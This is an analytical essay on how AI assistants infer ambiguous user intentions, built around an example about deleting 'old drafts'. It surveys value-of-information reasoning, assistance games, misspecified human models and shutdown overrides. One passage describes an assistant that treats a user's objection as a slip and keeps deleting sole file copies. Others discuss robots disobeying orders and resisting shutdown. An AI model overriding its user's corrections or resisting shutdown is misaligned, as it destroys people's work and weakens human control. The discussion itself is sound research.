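Still, the translation maps one model to another, not to the world, so it can't rule out a proxy function. Two models could also match very well on average but differ on details, such as whether "old drafts" means superseded drafts or untouched ones.

*Natural Latents* (2025) takes a mathematical approach to the question of when translation has to be possible. It concerns predictors that agree about what they can observe but may explain it with different hidden variables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two things they observe. A hidden variable Λ is an exact natural latent if it meets two conditions:

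1. once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, and vice versa; and
2. we can work out Λ from either one alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose two documents have the same title but are otherwise unrelated. The title is a natural latent because we can read it off either document and the documents have nothing else in common.

Suppose a second predictor uses a different hidden variable, M, which also accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, since both are Λ, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither can vary. So once M is fixed, Λ is fixed too, and we can work out the first predictor's variable from the second's. In the example, M must contain the title, though it may contain other things as well.

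This guarantee holds even if the two predictors have different designs, but its conditions are strict. An exact natural latent exists only if some constraint that can be read off each of the observed things accounts for everything they share, and often no such constraint exists. *Natural Latents* says that the interesting cases usually meet the conditions only approximately.

The argument doesn't refute Quine's claim that reference is indeterminate, because a proxy function could recode the values of Λ and both conditions would still hold. It is a stronger objection to the indeterminacy of whole sentences, since it identifies some hidden variables that any two successful predictors must be able to translate. Quine's hardest examples, such as sentences about neutrinos, may not involve such variables, because nobody can determine the mass of a neutrino from each of several everyday observations.

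The guarantee also covers only the cases on which the predictors agree. If these are the files in the first twenty folders, "superseded" and "untouched for a year" have the same value for every file. The two variables then translate perfectly into each other, but they require opposite actions in folder 21.

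## How should a system act when the intention stays uncertain?

Even if the assistant can't tell whether the user means A or B, it has to delete the only copy in folder 21, leave it alone or ask. The best choice depends on how likely each reading is, how much harm each mistake would do, and whether the user has formed any intention about such files.

### Unknown intentions and unformed ones

If the user meant superseded drafts all along, asking her about the only copy reveals that intention, though she would misreport it if she hurriedly answered "yes". If she has never thought about only copies, the question prompts her to form an intention, and she has no earlier one to misreport.

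The user's decision may depend on how the assistant asks. "Shall I delete the only copy?" draws attention to the loss, and "Shall I clear out this file that nobody has touched for a year?" to the clutter. She could say no to the first question and yes to the second without contradicting anything she had intended. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. An answer that changes with the wording therefore suggests that she hadn't yet formed an intention, though she may just have misunderstood one of the questions.

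*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies tools for creating things with AI, separates preferences that users haven't fully formed from intentions they have settled but failed to communicate. It reports that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from committed ones. The difference matters when an assistant stores a user's answer to reuse later. If the user reports a settled intention, the assistant can reasonably apply it to later folders. If she makes up her mind on the spot about one file, she may well decide differently about the next one.

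An assistant that helps a user form an intention also influences what she wants. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes assistants that suggest possibilities until users discover what they want. The paper assumes that users start with a general direction but acknowledges that some may have none and form their intentions entirely through the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence. To get a fair answer about folder 21, an assistant should therefore mention both that the file is the only copy and that nobody has touched it for a year.

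### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on A and B. In each of the first twenty folders, the user accepts its deletions. Let q be the chance that she would accept them in any one folder, which is the same on both readings because both predict the same deletions. The odds after twenty folders are

(1/1) × (q²⁰/q²⁰) = 1/1.

The odds are still even. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) make the same point about robots that help people in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. If a person's conduct is equally likely under two goals, observing it does not change the robot's belief about which goal the person has. The assistant's confidence in folder 21 should therefore come from something else, such as general knowledge that people rarely want to destroy the only copy of a text.

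Suppose a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 100, a question as a loss of 2, and a correct guess as no loss. If p is the chance that the deletion is wrong, deleting has an average loss of 100p. Asking has a loss of 2, assuming the answer settles the matter, so asking is better whenever p exceeds 2%. An assistant that is 95% sure the user means B has a 5% chance of being wrong, so it should still ask before it deletes.

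This is a value-of-information calculation, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. A fixed threshold, such as "ask when you are less than 90% sure", doesn't account for what is at stake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the burden on the user, in tasks ranging from guessing games to medical diagnosis.

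The user may also answer wrongly, perhaps because she misreads the question. *CAPTURE* (2026), which treats all mistakes as equally bad, adds the chance of a wrong answer to the penalty for asking. If acting on either wrong reading carried a penalty of 100 and users answered wrongly 5% of the time, asking would carry an average penalty of 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 for an assistant that relied only on the answer, so the threshold for asking would rise to 7%.

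But the assistant can also leave the file where it is. The table compares all three choices, assuming again that answers are reliable.

| Chance that the user means A | Delete | Ask | Keep, if an unwanted file costs 10 | Keep, if an unwanted file costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

If the disk is nearly full, keeping an unwanted file may count as a loss of 10, and asking is best when the chance of A is between 2% and 80%. If keeping an unwanted file counts as a loss of only 1, the assistant should never ask about a single file, because a question counts as a loss of 2. But if ten folders each hold such a file, keeping all ten means an average loss of 5 at even odds, so it is better to ask one question about sole copies in general.

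These figures assume that nobody can undo a deletion. If the file goes to a recycle bin and restoring it counts as a loss of 3, deleting it has an expected loss of only 1.5 at even odds, which is less than the loss from asking a question. But the user can restore the file only if she notices it is missing before the bin is emptied, and a user who trusts the assistant may not look.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this kind of calculation in ordinary language. It lists possible intentions, simulates how a user with each one would answer a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained to ask questions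 satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The new assistant asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models also tended to ask less when allowed to reason for longer, but this didn't reflect a judgement about whether a question would help.

A program simulated the users in these experiments, and it had the correct intention or preferences from the start. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked one of their simulators against human annotators, who agreed with it in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer. That agreement supports the results for users who know what they want, but the experiments didn't test what happens when users don't.

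If a user has never thought about sole copies, she means neither A nor B, so p can't be the chance that she means A. The assistant can instead treat p as the chance that she would regret the deletion. The arithmetic stays the same, but her answer is less certain to settle the matter, since she may regret a decision she made only because someone asked.

### What conduct can't reveal about a person's aims

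An assistant can learn something about what a user intends by watching her for longer instead of asking. If she ever deals with a sole copy herself, that will help it choose between A and B. But Armstrong and Mindermann identified a limit that more observation can't remove. What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only what they do.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. We can explain this in two ways:

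- She wants to win the money, and she judges from the cards that she probably has the better hand.
- She wants Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and she judges from his confidence that he has the tens.

The two goals are exact opposites, but each explains her call when we combine it with a suitable way of judging Bob's hand. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows his cards. Even then, we would have to assume she isn't making a mistake.

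Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a goal combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into behavior, including the person's biases. They prove that any goal fits any behavior, given the right planner, because a planner could ignore the goal and always produce that behavior. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given goal and planner, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

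| What the person wants | How well the person pursues it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Acts as observed, whatever the goal |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |

Once a program can reproduce someone's behavior, it needs only a few more lines to produce any of these explanations. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which the person has the opposite goal and plans so as to defeat it. The reversed version is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to include many details about human error.

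An observer has to assume something about Alice's competence to infer her goal, just as Davidson's interpreter needed charity to infer a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. But Davidson thought an interpreter cannot avoid assuming consistency, which would rule out the absurd explanations from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann treat such assumptions as something the observer adds.

The rival explanations resemble Quine's translation manuals, since they all fit everything the person does or would do. An assistant can still do harm by accepting one of them, because it uses its explanation of the user to decide how to help her. Suppose she says "No, keep that" about a file. One explanation is that she wants to keep the file. Another, which predicts the same words, is that she wants it gone and always says the opposite of what she wants. An assistant that accepted the second explanation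 would delete the file to help her.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't give up on inferring what people want. They argue that since we often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A language model may have picked up many of these assumptions from human writing, though the paper's theorem doesn't identify which ones. Following an instruction also requires less than a complete account of someone's preferences. If the user calmly says she didn't mean for the assistant to delete the only copy of a file, the assistant can take that as settling what she asked for, without deciding whether keeping the file is good for her.

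### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) made uncertainty about the user's goal part of the assistant's task. In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same score, which depends on how well the outcome serves the person's goal. Only the person knows the goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches what she does. It doesn't adopt her goal as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some rather than want coffee itself.

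In one example, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that expected her to work this way would conclude that she prefers staples, but not that the preference is slight. It would make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. She does better to make one of each. She loses 0.02 on her own turn, but she teaches the robot that her preference is slight, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

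Starting with the first twenty folders gets the work done efficiently, but the assistant learns little from them about what the user means by "old". A user who wanted to show it what she meant would start with a folder like number 21.

Early assistance games involved only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to a version of the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its assistant watches a player start a house, predicts what the finished house will look like, and helps to build it. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When players broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed others that were wrong in the same way. Mutual correction likewise requires a system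 to apply the user's "No, keep that" in folder 21 to similar cases in folder 22, though in the game a correction only had to last until the game ended.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask questions, because its score would depend on completing the task, not on whether the user liked its latest reply. They present this as future work and don't test it.

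### Confidence in the wrong model of the user

The main objection to assistance games is that the robot interprets everything the person does through a model of her. If the model is wrong, her conduct can make the robot confident of the wrong goal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that infers what a person wants with one that follows her orders. With a correct model, the inferring robot does at least as well on average, and it does better if she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her goals. But if its model leaves out something she cares about, it can do worse than the obedient robot, and it disobeys more often than it should.

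Suppose the assistant's model allows for users who care about the age and size of files, but not for users who care whether another copy exists. The user approves its deletions in twenty folders and objects in the twenty-first. Nothing in the model explains her objection, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and keeps deleting files that have no other copy.

The model can also be wrong about how people make mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who plans only a few steps ahead, and so goes for a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A robot that expects her to plan further ahead, with occasional random errors, will conclude that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the better one. In the experiments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

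A robot may also misjudge what options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who can't properly assess the cheaper of two products buys the one with flashy packaging, and the robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, such a mistake pushes the robot towards the opposite of the person's true goal. An assistant could make the same mistake if a user approved a whole list of deletions because her screen offered only "delete all" and "cancel".

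How much an imperfect model of the user matters depends on whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the conclusion. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that certain small biases in someone's behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error about what she wants. But it also identifies assumptions, which Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, under which the error about her goal grows only in proportion to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold for a particular assistant, improving its model of the user is worthwhile even if the model will never be perfect.

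A system can improve its model of the user by learning from what people actually do. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models which assumed people pursue a goal almost perfectly predicted real Minecraft players badly, and built houses much faster than people did. Models trained to imitate players predicted them far better, and the best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation and planning.

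Another remedy is for the system to consider more possibilities. Milli and colleagues found that a robot which considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones still learned what the person wanted, and obeyed more in the meantime. They also gave the robot a test for whether its model was missing something. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally, then keeps obeying unless it can explain nearly all of them by some preference in its model. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) similarly has a robot learn less from a correction that none of its hypotheses explains well. Either policy would have worked better in folder 21, where the assistant treated an objection it couldn't explain as a slip.

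Obedience works as a fallback only if the robot understands the order. In the model used by Milli and colleagues, an order names one of the robot's possible actions, so the robot can't misinterpret it. "Keep this file" is nearly as clear, but an assistant that decides to obey "Delete the old drafts" still has to choose between A and B.

The same goes for "stop". *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown command should work even if the robot's beliefs about the person's goals are badly wrong. It suggests a small, carefully checked piece of software that can override the robot. The override lets the user limit the damage when the assistant is confidently mistaken, though it can't tell the assistant what "old" means.

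A robot can also fail to learn because it expects the person to ignore it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot who take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. The shape she wants requires her to place the next block at the side. The other shape allows either the side or the top. Suppose the robot gives her shape a probability b. If it assumes that she builds as though she were alone, she places the block at the side with certainty if she wants her shape, and half the time if she wants the other. After she does so, the robot's belief in her shape should be

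b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is one quarter, this comes to only 0.4, so the robot keeps building the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would be worse, because it fits only the shape she doesn't want. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing she can do on that turn will stop it.

Their solution is for the robot to assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have removed all doubt by placing the block on top, so when she places it at the side, the robot infers that she doesn't want that shape. The driver who is low on petrol interprets her companion's remark about the station in a similar way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in one step in a certain class of games. Critics had worried that it would backfire if the person wasn't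 trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least makes the robot more responsive to what she does, which gives her more control.

### Goals that the user hasn't settled

All these remedies assume there is a goal to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the goal as fixed from the start and known to the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the goal change from one round to the next, but the person still knows it in each round. The Minecraft players also had a particular house to build.

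*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if some of a person's values can't be measured on a common scale, the single function that assistance games try to estimate doesn't exist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats an assistance game as a signalling game like the one with red and green labels. The robot knows neither the person's tastes nor how prone she is to error. The paper begins by assuming that she can compare any two options, but a user who has never weighed free space against the loss of a sole copy may not be able to compare those.

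A defender can say that the assistant should estimate what she would want after thinking it over. That is reasonable if she would reach the same view however the subject came up. If her view would depend on which question the assistant asked, there is no single answer to estimate, and a confident estimate would hide the assistant's part in shaping her view. In that case, the assistant has a good reason to keep the only copy while she decides, because deleting it can't be undone.
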